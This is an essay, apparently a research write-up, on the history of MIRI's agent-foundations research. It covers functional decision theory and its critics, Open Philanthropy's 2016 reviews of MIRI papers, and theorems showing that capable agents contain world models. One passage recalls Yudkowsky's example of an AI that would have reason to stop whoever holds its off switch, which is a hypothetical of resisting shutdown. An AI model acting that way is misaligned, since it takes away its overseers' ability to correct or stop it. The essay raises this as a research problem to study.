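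An updateless agent follows the policy that would have been best before he knew how things would turn out, rather than choosing what is best now that he is in the city. If death counts as a loss of $1,000,000, a policy of paying loses him about $11,000 on average, nearly all of it from the one time in a hundred that the driver misjudges him. A policy of refusing loses him about $990,000 on average, so he pays.

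Counterfactual mugging is harder to accept. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails she asks for $100. On heads she pays $10,000, but only to people who would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin lands tails. An updateless agent still pays, because the policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average before the toss. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a forum post, describes such an agent as acting as if it were all its copies at once, in both the heads world and the tails world.

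The agent still uses what it learns, because a policy can assign a different act to each observation. Someone who finds out that she prefers hummus to avocado can still order hummus. She just doesn't judge the policy by the one situation she is in.

The same reasoning applies to blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to publish a secret that would cost the victim $1,000,000 and demands $1,000, but only approaches people she expects to pay. If she wrongly approaches a committed refuser 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so a functional agent refuses even after receiving the threat. If she made this mistake more than 0.1% of the time, the agent would pay.

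### Supposing the impossible

An agent using functional decision theory has to consider what would have happened if a fixed computation had given a different output, which is called a logical counterfactual. A program's code and inputs determine its output, so supposing any other output contradicts logic, like supposing that 6,288 and 1,048 don't add up to 7,336.

Causal theorists have a well-developed method for their own version of the question, Judea Pearl's technique, which starts from a graph of what causes what. To evaluate an act, one sets the act in the graph, recalculates everything it affects and leaves the rest unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares reuse the technique but set the output of the agent's decision procedure, so they need a graph showing which other facts depend on that output. Pearl explained how to work out a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody has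 done the same for a graph of logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent has one, and call finding it "perhaps the largest open problem" for the theory.

Researchers were reassured that mathematicians reason without trouble about conjectures that may turn out to be false. The comparison covers only part of the problem, because a mathematician working on an open conjecture doesn't know the answer, while an agent may already know what it is going to do. Logical induction assigns probabilities to unsettled statements, but it doesn't explain what would follow from a statement already known to be false.

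### Five dollars or ten

The five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss, uses mathematical logic to show what can go wrong. An agent can take and keep either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the rules of its world, and it decides by looking for proofs about how much each choice would earn. If it finds a proof that taking the five earns more than taking the ten, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

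Let S be the statement "If the agent takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets nothing." The agent can prove S as follows.

1. Suppose that S has a proof. The agent will find it, and since $5 is more than nothing, it will take the five.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take the ten. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
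4. The agent can therefore prove that if S has a proof, S is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, anything for which the agent can prove this has a proof. So S has a proof.

If it searches for long enough, the agent finds this proof and takes the five. It has made no logical error, because S is true. The agent does not take the ten, so any statement about what it gets "if it takes the ten" is true by default. But the agent needed to know what it would have earned by taking the ten, and the proof doesn't establish that.

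Evidential theorists face a related difficulty, because the usual formula doesn't define a value for an act that the agent is certain she won't take. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an evidential agent can be led to do anything if she starts out certain enough. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects the argument in his blog post *On Functional Decision Theory*. He notes that many theorists allow probabilities conditional on an event with probability zero.

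The proof-based agent can be repaired by having it look first for an act that provably earns $10, and only then consider smaller sums. It can prove from the rules of its world that taking the ten earns $10, so it takes the ten. Unless its proof system is unsound, it cannot prove that taking the five earns $10, because it would then take the five and make that conclusion false. Demski, commenting on another critique of the functional theory, mentions such agents as a sign that logical counterfactuals may have a sensible definition. But he accepts that in some puzzles they still take both boxes when their designers would prefer them to take one. For example, an agent with enough computing power may work out the predictor's forecast and then treat it as settled.

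### Why Schwarz and MacAskill reject the theory

Schwarz refereed the functional decision theory paper for a philosophy journal. He suggested that the editors reconsider it after major revisions, but it had already been through one round, and they rejected it. He published most of his report to explain why philosophers found the theory hard to accept, and added that he thought it was wrong.

Schwarz first objects to how functional decision theory handles blackmail. He thinks someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar should obviously pay. An agent following the theory refuses, because people who refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz replies that this person has already received one and can't now choose not to have received it. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other accepts.

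Schwarz also describes a man deciding whether to have children, who knows that they would make him miserable. The man believes that his father faced the same choice and followed the functional theory. If the theory's answer were "no", the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So if he follows the theory, he has children and is miserable, while a causal theorist in his position stays childless and happy. A reader objected that such a family could not exist if father and son were certain to choose alike, since nobody could explain why the first ancestor had children. Schwarz replied that he had meant only that they were likely to choose alike.

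Schwarz's most technical objection concerns impossible suppositions. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept every consequence, including contradictions. If an agent reasons that way about its own output, it will conclude that two-boxing would leave box B empty and also fill it with a million dollars, or with a round square. Schwarz knows of no good model of impossible suppositions that avoids this result.

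The philosopher William MacAskill raised a different set of problems in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). In his best-known case, a person must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the person to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there after predicting that the person would take the right box. An agent that follows functional decision theory takes the left box, even though this means burning to death. MacAskill thinks that people who know exactly what each act will bring about should choose the act with the better result, and that any theory that breaks this rule is hopeless.

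Demski, who had commented on a draft, replied under the post that the agent should be judged by the odds given in the problem. An agent disposed to take the left box almost always finds it empty and saves $100. Even if burning to death counted as a loss of a billion billion dollars, a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of it would have an expected cost of only a ten-thousandth of a cent. Demski compared MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who takes an excellent bet, loses, and calls the bet irrational.

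Another commenter, though broadly sympathetic to updateless choice, thought MacAskill was partly right. If the predictor works by running a simulation, the person looking at the bomb may be the simulation. Someone who cares only about themselves might reason that if they are simulated, their choice does them no harm, and if they are real, they should take the right-hand box. An updateless agent can't be selfish in this way, because it doesn't care which of its copies it is. That may suit an artificial agent whose designers can choose its values, but many people seem to have this kind of selfishness.

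MacAskill also asks when a prediction depends on an agent's reasoning at all. If most Scots take one box and most English people take both, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where someone is from. With Nozick's payoffs, evidential decision theory favours taking one box if the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. But this predictor hasn't modelled the agent's reasoning, so an agent following functional decision theory would presumably take both boxes. Demski thought that might be the right answer, at least when the prediction is this crude.

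Suppose next that a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. Whether the two machines run the same computation depends on what the minus sign means in that country. MacAskill concludes that there is often no fact about whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm, and that the theory is no more than a "promissory note" until someone explains its counterfactuals. Demski agrees that defining them is a serious problem but argues that causal theorists face it too, because the physical world may itself be a mathematical structure, in which case supposing a different act also means supposing different mathematics. Few causal theorists are likely to accept that premise.

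Many of these disputes depend on what a decision theory is for. MacAskill distinguishes between judging an act and judging the kind of agent one should be. A causal theorist can hold that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma and that one is still better off being someone who cooperates. Schwarz similarly suggests building causal agents who care about others, or who are too proud to pay a blackmailer. Demski instead wants a theory in which the best agent also performs the best acts, because a causal agent would choose to follow a different theory in many future problems, while a functional agent would keep its own.

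### From rejection to publication

MIRI's ideas reached a leading philosophy journal in 2020, when the *Journal of Philosophy* published "Cheating Death in Damascus", a defence of functional decision theory by Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares. The title refers to an old story in which a man meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death already had an appointment with him.

Yudkowsky and Soares had used the same story against causal theorists. In their version, Death predicts perfectly where the man will be and waits for him there, and fleeing costs $1,000. A functional agent sees that he will die either way, so he stays and keeps the money. A causal agent who expects to stay in Damascus thinks Aleppo would be safer, and one who expects to flee to Aleppo thinks Damascus would be. Under a procedure Joyce proposed, the causal agent ends up undecided, with a 50.05% chance of staying.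 He also refuses to pay one dollar for a truly random coin, which would give him a real 50% chance of escape. He calculates that he already has that chance, because he treats Death's location as independent of his choice.

Philosophers take this instability seriously. In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon argues that risk-averse causal theorists can deal with some related puzzles, but describes the purest cases as an open problem. Schwarz has discussed two 2021 papers, one by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer and one by Dmitri Gallow, that raise problems for causal theorists who make several choices in a row. Ahmed's related objection starts from the simplest argument for taking both boxes, which is that nobody should choose an act they know to be worse for them than another. According to *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a discussion of his book, Ahmed argues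 that the same motive supports a similar rule for sequences of choices, and that causal theorists appear to break it.

These authors test causal decision theory on new cases, much as their predecessors did in the 1970s. They are still refining the older theories, and defining logical counterfactuals would be a different project.

The forum debate has also continued. A defence of the functional theory from August 2025 blames many critiques on confusion about Newcomb-like problems. In June 2026, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* called the theory too vague to give real recommendations, and wildly implausible wherever it does give them. Readers gave it a score of 7 on the Effective Altruism Forum and minus 13 on LessWrong. Its author maintained that decision theory is about which choices are rational, not about how to program an AI. A reply on LessWrong called this an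 attempt to win by definition. It also said, without giving figures, that many of the most accomplished philosophers now work in industry, where a good number accept some form of the theory. In July 2026, two more posts proposed a "pragmatic" version of the theory and a new name for the approach, "commitment theory".

### More puzzles than before

In 2023 Dai himself wrote that he was no longer sure updateless decision theory was even on the right track. He thought its main effect had been to show that decision theory was more puzzling than anyone had realised, and that MIRI might have interested more philosophers by presenting it that way. He later added that this was a little unfair, since in the early days the theory had seemed to solve several problems at once.

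In one of his puzzles, 90% of a population are updateless agents and 10% are causal agents. They meet in random pairs, nobody can tell who is who, and each pair plays the prisoner's dilemma once, for the same sums as the twins. If the updateless agents cooperate, each earns 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 on average. The causal agents always defect and earn 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000. They earn $1,000 more than the updateless agents whatever the mix. A causal agent in that population therefore has no reason to become updateless, although everyone would be far poorer if all of them were causal.

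The puzzle makes it harder to settle the dispute by experiment. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated a contest between agents that followed the three theories and reported that the functional agents did well. But the winner of such a contest depends on which games the agents play and whether they can recognise one another. Schwarz and MacAskill already accept that functional agents earn more in some environments, but they deny that this makes the agents' choices rational.

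The other problems Dai raises include the selfishness that came up in the bomb case, and how people, who can't read their own source code, could know whose choices match theirs. He also worries about commitment races, in which each agent rushes to commit before the others and so doesn't think things through first. Vanessa Kosoy replied that her work on infra-Bayesianism could resolve all of these problems. While working through the population puzzle for him, she found that some of her claims were wrong and corrected them. Dai still considered most of the problems wide open.

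### Was philosophy the wrong parent?

The parent-discipline explanation fits decision theory poorly. MIRI's researchers had decades of puzzles, formal theories and expert criticism to start from, and they used much of it. Yet eight years passed between Dai's proposal and functional decision theory, which still lacked a definition of the counterfactuals it depends on. By comparison, work on logical uncertainty produced its main theorem four years after Demski's first procedure.

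A defender could answer that MIRI borrowed too little from philosophy. Schwarz complained that Yudkowsky and Soares ignored almost all of the detailed versions of causal decision theory, and MacAskill noted that academic decision theorists had said very little in public about functional decision theory. Closer contact with philosophers would probably have produced a clearer paper sooner, but it would not have supplied a theory of impossible suppositions, because philosophers didn't have a satisfactory one.

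Another reply is that philosophy was the wrong kind of field for this work to start from, because it has no method that forces people to agree. Anyone who follows the proof in the five-and-ten problem has to accept that the agent takes the five. In the bomb case, by contrast, MacAskill and Demski agree about the odds and the payoffs but still disagree about what to do. No measurement would help, because they don't disagree about anything a measurement could reveal.

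This seems right about philosophy, but it changes the explanation. If a parent discipline speeds up research only when it can show which definitions are good, then the speed-up depends on that relevance check, as the feedback explanation holds. That explanation predicted that an old field without such a check would bring no speed-up, which fits what happened.

Intrinsic difficulty also fits this history. Able people had methods and decades of time, yet the older field had not solved the problem MIRI got stuck on. But this evidence is weaker than the dates suggest, because the 2020 survey reached only 48 decision theorists, and most philosophers who study choice have had little need for logical counterfactuals. They think about people rather than programs that can read their own code.

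Part of the stalemate may arise because some people ask which act is rational while others ask which agent to build. They can disagree indefinitely even if both questions are easy. But most of the problems on Dai's list are about which agent to build, and they would remain even if philosophers agreed about Newcomb's problem.

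## What a parent field supplies, and how much of it agent foundations had

MIRI's decision theorists got puzzles, formal theories and critics from philosophy, but philosophers had no method for settling the resulting arguments. A different parent field might have given them more. The table lists six inputs a parent field can supply, with mechanistic interpretability as an example of a field that had all six.

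| Input | How it speeds up a new field | What interpretability took from machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Researchers start from methods that already work | Mathematics for training and analysing networks |
| Trained recruits | Newcomers need months of preparation instead of years | Students who had already built networks |
| Agreed problems | Separate groups can compare and combine results | Networks that anyone could examine and nobody could explain |
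| Referees and venues | Authors learn of errors early, and good work finds readers | Conferences and journals whose reviewers knew the material |
| Jobs and prestige | People can spend a career in the field | Posts in AI companies and university departments |
| Shared tools | Nobody has to build the equipment first | Software and trained models |

The most detailed evidence on these inputs for agent foundations dates from 2016, when a funder asked computer scientists from outside the field to judge MIRI's work.

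### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with a programme on AI risk, was deciding how much money to give MIRI. Its staff found the research hard to assess, so they asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months. They wanted the selection to favour work by newer staff, to see what another new hire might contribute. They also wanted to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, one of their own advisers.

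Christiano was one of four technical advisers who took part, along with Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah. Two of them reviewed each written paper, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano heard it presented.

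The outside reviewers mostly checked correctness. They assessed whether the work was new, whether its arguments held, whether it drew on the right earlier research, and how long someone else would need to do the same work. Open Philanthropy asked its own advisers mostly about relevance, including whether the paper dealt with a real obstacle to safe AI and how far it helped.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five outside reviews and four by advisers.

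| Paper | Subject | What it would take to match it, according to outside reviewers | Promise for AI safety, according to advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Software that proves things about its own proof system | About 20 people in the world could start at once and finish in under a year | "Fairly typical" (one adviser), "less promising than usual" (another) |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Probabilities for mathematical sentences that respect the logical links between them | No estimate | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
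| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish | A couple of weeks for an expert, plus a month or two to write it up properly (one reviewer), or a day or two for a graduate student (another) | "Less promising than usual" or "no special claim to relevance" |

The first paper did best. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had built a model of HOL, a formal logic that proof-checking software uses, inside HOL itself. Their method assumes that certain enormous infinite sets exist. If a statement can be proved inside the model using n of these sets, the software can prove outside the model that the statement is true, assuming that n + 1 of them exist. A self-updating program could therefore approve a finite chain of successors, using up one assumption at each step. The outside reviewer knew of no earlier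 system that could do this to any chosen depth in a general-purpose logic. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried it on a real self-updating program, and the reviewer urged them to do so next.

The reviewers of "Inductive Coherence" accepted the mathematics but doubted its value. One was working on how to make good decisions with limited computing power, a question close to MIRI's own, and saw no reason to care about the particular properties the paper guaranteed. The algorithm's running time was double-exponential, and someone who stopped it early would not know how close its answer was to the final one. The reviewer, who was enthusiastic about the general area, had skimmed two or three other MIRI papers and called their authors "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities".

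An adviser's example of the research they would rather see was a correction to Q-learning, a popular method for training systems through rewards. Q-learning tends to overestimate how good a situation is. Researchers had recently found a way to correct this, and performance improved when they applied it to modern systems. Machine learning as a field rewards this kind of progress, in which researchers fix a known fault and test the fix.

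The delay paper got the worst reviews. Open Philanthropy had chosen two outside reviewers for their expertise, and they disagreed about whether the paper belonged to an existing line of research. One listed nine earlier works on learning from late feedback, said the existing framework would have been entirely sufficient, and found gaps in the main proof that looked fixable with considerable effort. The other thought the setup was so new that it had no earlier work to build on.

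### An unsupervised graduate student

Open Philanthropy summed up the work it had reviewed as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from the HOL paper and one unfinished paper that divided its reviewers. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, and thought the same student would have produced substantially more with it.

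This comparison comes close to the parent-discipline explanation, because it holds talent fixed and attributes the lost time to not having somebody who knew the subject. But it was a rough impression, and people disputed it. One forum user said they would be ecstatic if a bright student who was told to work on AI safety and then left alone came back with what MIRI had done. When someone suggested that the reviewers had been counting papers, an adviser replied that this was definitely not how they had worked.

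The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI (AI with very large effects on society) within 20 years. Some thought that solving the problems MIRI was working on could be beneficial but that progress would be difficult.

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year. It gave anything at all partly because it did not fully trust its own verdict, as it had struggled to find people clearly qualified to judge the work. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics the longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. MIRI (2016) announced the money as its largest grant to date and still planned to double its research team.

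### How Soares and Yudkowsky defended the work

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) accepted much of the criticism. He agreed with almost everything in the harshest review, the one that had estimated a day or two of a graduate student's time. He admitted that the faulty proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. He wrote that MIRI's notation was stranger than necessary because "we aren't natives to this subfield".

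The reviewer who listed the earlier literature had asked why the paper did not use the field's simplest method, a weighted average that favours forecasters with better records. Soares answered that the paper had been built around a case where this method fails. In that case, the results come in blocks, each ten times as long as the last. A single fair coin toss decides every result in a block, and nobody sees any of them until the block ends. After a long block of heads, a forecaster who always says "heads" has the best record, because that block outweighs all the earlier ones together. The weighted average then favours this forecaster throughout the next block, even though that block is equally likely to be tails.

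So the expert on delayed feedback had recommended a tool that suits the field's usual problems but fails on MIRI's. Soares had predicted something like this in a forecast written before the reviews. He expected outsiders to accuse the paper of missing obvious simplifications, most of which would have disconnected it from the question MIRI cared about.

He also thought the reviewers had missed the point by reading the two papers on logical uncertainty separately. One paper gave a way to respect logical relationships between claims, and the other gave a way to learn from patterns in them. Neither algorithm interested him much by itself, but he was surprised that the simple methods for the two tasks were incompatible. Trying to combine their advantages had led to logical induction.

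He predicted the general reception well but the details less well. He gave the delay paper an 8% chance of a good outside review, "Inductive Coherence" 20%, and the HOL paper 10%. The HOL paper got the best review. He also said he would be "quite surprised" if anyone found the delay result incorrect.

Yudkowsky's contribution was an email written before the reviews, but its argument still counts against judging such work by its difficulty. He wrote that progress in AI safety at this stage mostly consists of getting clearer about a problem. In his example, people used to joke that holding an AI's off switch might be dangerous, since the AI would have a reason to stop whoever held it. Stuart Armstrong then proposed a way to make an AI indifferent to whether anyone pressed the switch. The proposal failed completely, but Yudkowsky still considered it a large advance on the joke, because afterwards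 people could see an open problem.

He thought that a technique that eventually works will probably have a core that fits in three paragraphs, and that a reviewer who hasn't spent five years on the problem will read it and think they could have come up with it themselves. In his view, difficult proofs often mean that researchers are still flailing.

He may be right, since plenty of good ideas look obvious afterwards. But a reviewer can't tell from an idea's simplicity whether it took five years or one afternoon. In established fields, this problem eases over time as other people use the good ideas and ignore the rest. Few people outside MIRI used its ideas, and Soares acknowledged that he found it "really difficult" to pass on the intuitions behind its choice of problems. He hoped that a record of solving those problems, or failing to, would make the intuitions easier to judge.

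### One reader and $3.75 million

Open Philanthropy funded MIRI again in 2017, sooner than it had planned, with $3.75 million over three years. This was two and a half times as much per year as the first grant and was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

Open Philanthropy had two main reasons for making a large grant to MIRI. The first was a single, very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher with an interest in AI safety and an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work. The second reason was that it had by then made several more AI safety grants, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. Its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical, but it now saw a much more robust case that MIRI's research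 had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

A second good review would hardly have had this effect in a field with hundreds of referees. The episode shows how few people could vouch for the research, and how much MIRI gained when someone highly regarded in machine learning did so. It is weaker evidence on whether logical induction was relevant to safe AI, because the advisers still doubted that.

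Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's technical safety work, followed up the reservations of 2016 in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017). All five results in the review came from the part of the agenda named in that title. Dewey hoped to advance the discussion and did not claim to settle it. He posted his assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum because he considered its readers the most appropriate audience, and Soares replied in the comments. In an established field, a funder's specialist and the head of a laboratory could have had this argument in a journal read by other specialists.

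### What agent foundations had of each input

Agent foundations had plenty of techniques to borrow. Soares used logic because it was the main tool mathematicians had for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7", and because logicians had already developed so much theory for it. He did not expect advanced AI systems to be built on it. Some odder borrowings also worked, and Soares called results like these "low-hanging fruit on strange branches". For example, Löb's theorem, an obstacle to self-trust, helped MIRI show how non-identical programs can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma without being open to exploitation.

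Agent foundations was weaker on shared tools. MIRI wanted Kumar to take the HOL work further, but the project was slow because HOL itself needed development first. MIRI was lucky that Kumar was a major contributor to HOL and could do some of that development himself. By contrast, an interpretability researcher who needs a network to study can usually download one.

Trained recruits were scarce for some of the work. The HOL paper required both metamathematics, the mathematical study of proof, and serious programming, and its outside reviewer thought few people were good enough at both. The reviewer wrote that universities could produce a few such doctorates a year but mostly put their effort into more fashionable subjects. Other MIRI work needed less specialized training. Another reviewer thought any competent graduate student could have produced the delay paper's main results. For that paper,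 MIRI lacked someone who knew the neighbouring literature.

MIRI did have a list of problems. Its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* gave most space to designing an agent that would reliably pursue a set of objectives, because this offered the most questions people could already work on. But the computer scientists who read the papers kept asking why these were the right questions. Soares said the choice depended heavily on mathematical intuition. A list that only its authors find compelling doesn't let separate groups build on each other's results.

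Agent foundations also had venues, but they were scattered. A MIRI staff member counted ten papers from January 2015 to March 2016 that were directly related to MIRI's technical agendas. MIRI's papers from these years appeared at conferences on theorem proving, on logic and rationality, on uncertainty in AI and on artificial general intelligence. These conferences had different audiences, so someone who attended only one would have seen a fraction of the research. Soares based his forecast of the 2016 reviews on ones that MIRI had received from a large general AI conference. He expected reviewers to find the work well written and correct, but to say that they did not quite understand what problem it was meant to solve.

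Jobs in agent foundations depended mainly on one employer, MIRI, and its donors. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015. Soares told Open Philanthropy that with $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would spend no more time raising money. That budget would have paid for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones, fewer people than many mathematics departments employ. Open Philanthropy expected MIRI to attract less money from traditional sources than most other research it could fund.

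### Parents that MIRI did not use

Logic, philosophy, economics and theoretical computer science all existed in 2013, so MIRI could perhaps have had a parent field if it had wanted one. Open Philanthropy was concerned that MIRI had little contact with mainstream academia. Taylor, a recent hire, was the only staff member with much practical machine learning experience. Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI often communicated idiosyncratically and undiplomatically, which had made some AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem and others afraid of being associated with it.

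Several reviewers named relevant research that the papers did not cite, including work on how long proofs must be and on how a learner could identify a language from examples. An adviser found the proof in the delay paper more complicated than the standard approach and could not tell how much of the added complexity came from unfamiliarity with the literature. Mistakes like these slow down a small team, and one colleague from the right subfield could have prevented many of them.

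Closer contact would not have solved everything, though. A LessWrong commenter later argued that MIRI had missed little criticism by becoming secretive, because most of academia and industry had shown no interest while its work was public. The few outsiders who engaged, such as Christiano and Dai, had mostly said they didn't see why the work would succeed.

MIRI had also chosen its problems partly because nobody else would work on them. Soares expected to achieve more with questions that did not suit the established methods of computer science. He hoped some of them were deep but not especially hard, and had gone unsolved only because the usual ways of thinking did not fit them. He thought a nonprofit was the right place to work on such questions because they were often "an awkward fit for academia".

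Agent foundations therefore lacked a parent field partly because it chose questions that academics had neglected, and this complicates the test. Academics neglect some questions by accident, and logical induction may have answered one of those. Other neglected questions are too vague or too difficult, and progress on them would be slow even with good referees and a full department.

### Chaos theory and the first paradigm

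Some fields have formed without an obvious parent. Alex Altair and Elizabeth, two LessWrong writers, discussed chaos theory as a possible model for agent foundations. Chaos theory studies systems that follow exact rules, sometimes very simple ones, and still become impossible to predict far ahead. It interested Elizabeth because the same set of equations seemed to describe the weather, eye movements and a dripping tap, so a discovery about one might help with the others. She compared this to plate tectonics, which explained both mountain ranges and the magnetic stripes on the ocean floor.

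The two were still planning their study, and Altair said he had not yet looked into the field's history. Elizabeth also acknowledged that chaos theory might not be a real category. Their conversation is useful mainly for Altair's view of how agent foundations could get its first paradigm. He thinks somebody will publish a framework and everyone who reads it will agree that it is right. He does not expect the paradigm to come from explaining a large body of data.

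His model is the work that led to Turing machines. In the early twentieth century, mathematicians agreed that some procedures are calculations a person could carry out, but they had no definition of such an "effective method". They proposed several, and Turing's was the most convincing because it described someone following instructions step by step. Within a few years, people had proved that the other proposals were either equivalent to his or covered only part of it. Altair thinks Claude Shannon's definition of information won acceptance in a similar way.

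When Elizabeth asked whether agent foundations was already reducing anyone's confusion, he answered, "Oh, no." Soares was less harsh in 2018, when he counted logical induction as progress in reducing confusion.

The story also shows how much Turing owed to his audience. Mathematicians already wanted a definition of effective method, had rival proposals to compare with his, and had the training to prove how the proposals were related. Shannon's theorems were plainly useful to people building communications systems. Even chaos theory, on Altair's and Elizabeth's account, dealt with systems that people were already studying for other reasons, and it gave weather forecasters a reason not to attempt forecasts a year ahead. A definition of an embedded agent would have had no comparable audience in 2016.

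### Several parents and no owner

We can say that a field owns a question if its members would recognise an answer and reward whoever found it. Mathematical logic owned the question of what counts as an effective method. Agent foundations could borrow from several parent fields, but none of them owned its central question. Logicians could say whether a self-trusting proof system was consistent, learning theorists could say whether a forecaster would eventually predict as well as its rivals, and philosophers could say whether a theory of choice gave the right answer in Newcomb's problem. None of them had to care whether these results added up to an account of an agent that is part of its world.

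This version of the parent-discipline explanation fits the evidence better than the claim that no parent existed. It accounts for the two experts' disagreement over whether the delay paper had any predecessors. It is also consistent with the success of the HOL paper, which Fallenstein wrote with a specialist in theorem proving and published at that field's conference. As far as Soares remembered, the paper left out the AI motivation entirely. Its outside reviewer could see what it added to an existing line of work and judged it on that basis.

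The advisers were much less impressed when they considered whether the same paper mattered for AI safety. One called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited" about it as safety research because they expected future systems to reason by rules of thumb and use proof only occasionally. So the parent field had helped MIRI produce a better paper and could certify the result, but it offered no assessment of whether MIRI was working on the right problem.

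With only three papers, the pattern could also be due to Kumar's ability or to one generous reviewer. A question may also lack an owner because capable people have looked at it and decided it leads nowhere. Christiano's position counts slightly against that, since he had thought about these topics the longest and was the most hopeful of the advisers. But someone who lost hope early would probably have stopped thinking about them.

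## Agency research carried out inside established fields

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on self-trusting proof systems received a good review in 2016 partly because theorem proving was already a field with its own experts. Four other research programmes have studied agents from within established fields, drawing on causal inference, learning theory, the physics of prediction, and algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Their questions resemble MIRI's, so they are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, although nobody assigned the questions to the groups at random.

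### Causal models and the need for a world model

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems through rewards, have long argued about whether agents need an internal model of the world. In 1991 Rodney Brooks proposed that intelligent behaviour doesn't require one, because an agent can react directly to the world. Engineers have since trained many capable agents without building a model in. So when researchers asked whether such agents learn one anyway, people in the field already cared about the question and could recognise an answer.

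Richens and Everitt (2024) studied agency using Pearl's causal graphs in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They added a node for the agent's decision and another for what the agent wants, and asked what an agent must know if it keeps choosing well after someone changes how its world works.

Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and a man takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not. Now suppose a machine forces rain with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone. The man knows q and chooses well at every value of it. The chance of rain is q + 0.2(1 − q), which reaches 50% when q is 37.5%, so he starts taking the umbrella there. An observer who sees the value of q at which he switches can calculate the 20% without observing the weather. Forcing other things, such as a low reading on his barometer, shows which of them he treats as causes of rain.

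Richens and Everitt proved that this works for almost all decision problems of this kind. The choices of an agent that adapts perfectly to every such change reveal the whole causal graph behind the outcomes it cares about, along with the probabilities. If the agent is slightly imperfect, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion. But the theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, just as the man's choice doesn't affect the weather. This excludes most planning, which aims to change the environment.

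*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) is about planning. The agent moves between a finite number of states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. It receives goals made up of sub-goals to achieve in order.

An observer can recover an agent's knowledge by offering it a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a certain door 70% of the time. The robot must push the door ten times and choose whether to aim for at most r openings or more than r. With r = 6, "more than six" has a 65% chance, so a good agent aims for that. With r = 7, "at most seven" has a 62% chance, so it switches. An observer who sees only the switch can infer that the door opens between 65% and 74% of the time, and more pushes would narrow the range.

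The main theorem limits the error in the recovered probability P̂ of an outcome whose true probability is P:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of sub-goals in a goal the agent can handle. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent, so δ = 0.5 means that it succeeds at least half as often. If δ = 0.5 and n = 101, the probability of an outcome that truly occurs 50% of the time can be estimated from the agent's behaviour to within 10 percentage points. With n = 10,001, the margin falls to one point. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have learned an accurate model if it can handle goals with enough sub-goals.

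Short-sighted agents, which care only about the next moment, are an exception. Such an agent can choose perfectly between two buttons if it knows which is more likely to open the door, even if it doesn't know whether that button works 51% or 99% of the time.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed some goals completely, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem would suggest. This is encouraging, though the environment was very small.

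In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator" theorem, which people often cite as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the proof would count even doing the same thing in every situation as a model, and they refer readers to a 2021 discussion by Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations. Established fields had thus relied on a weak theorem for decades, and Wentworth had written about its flaw before Richens and colleagues published a stronger one.

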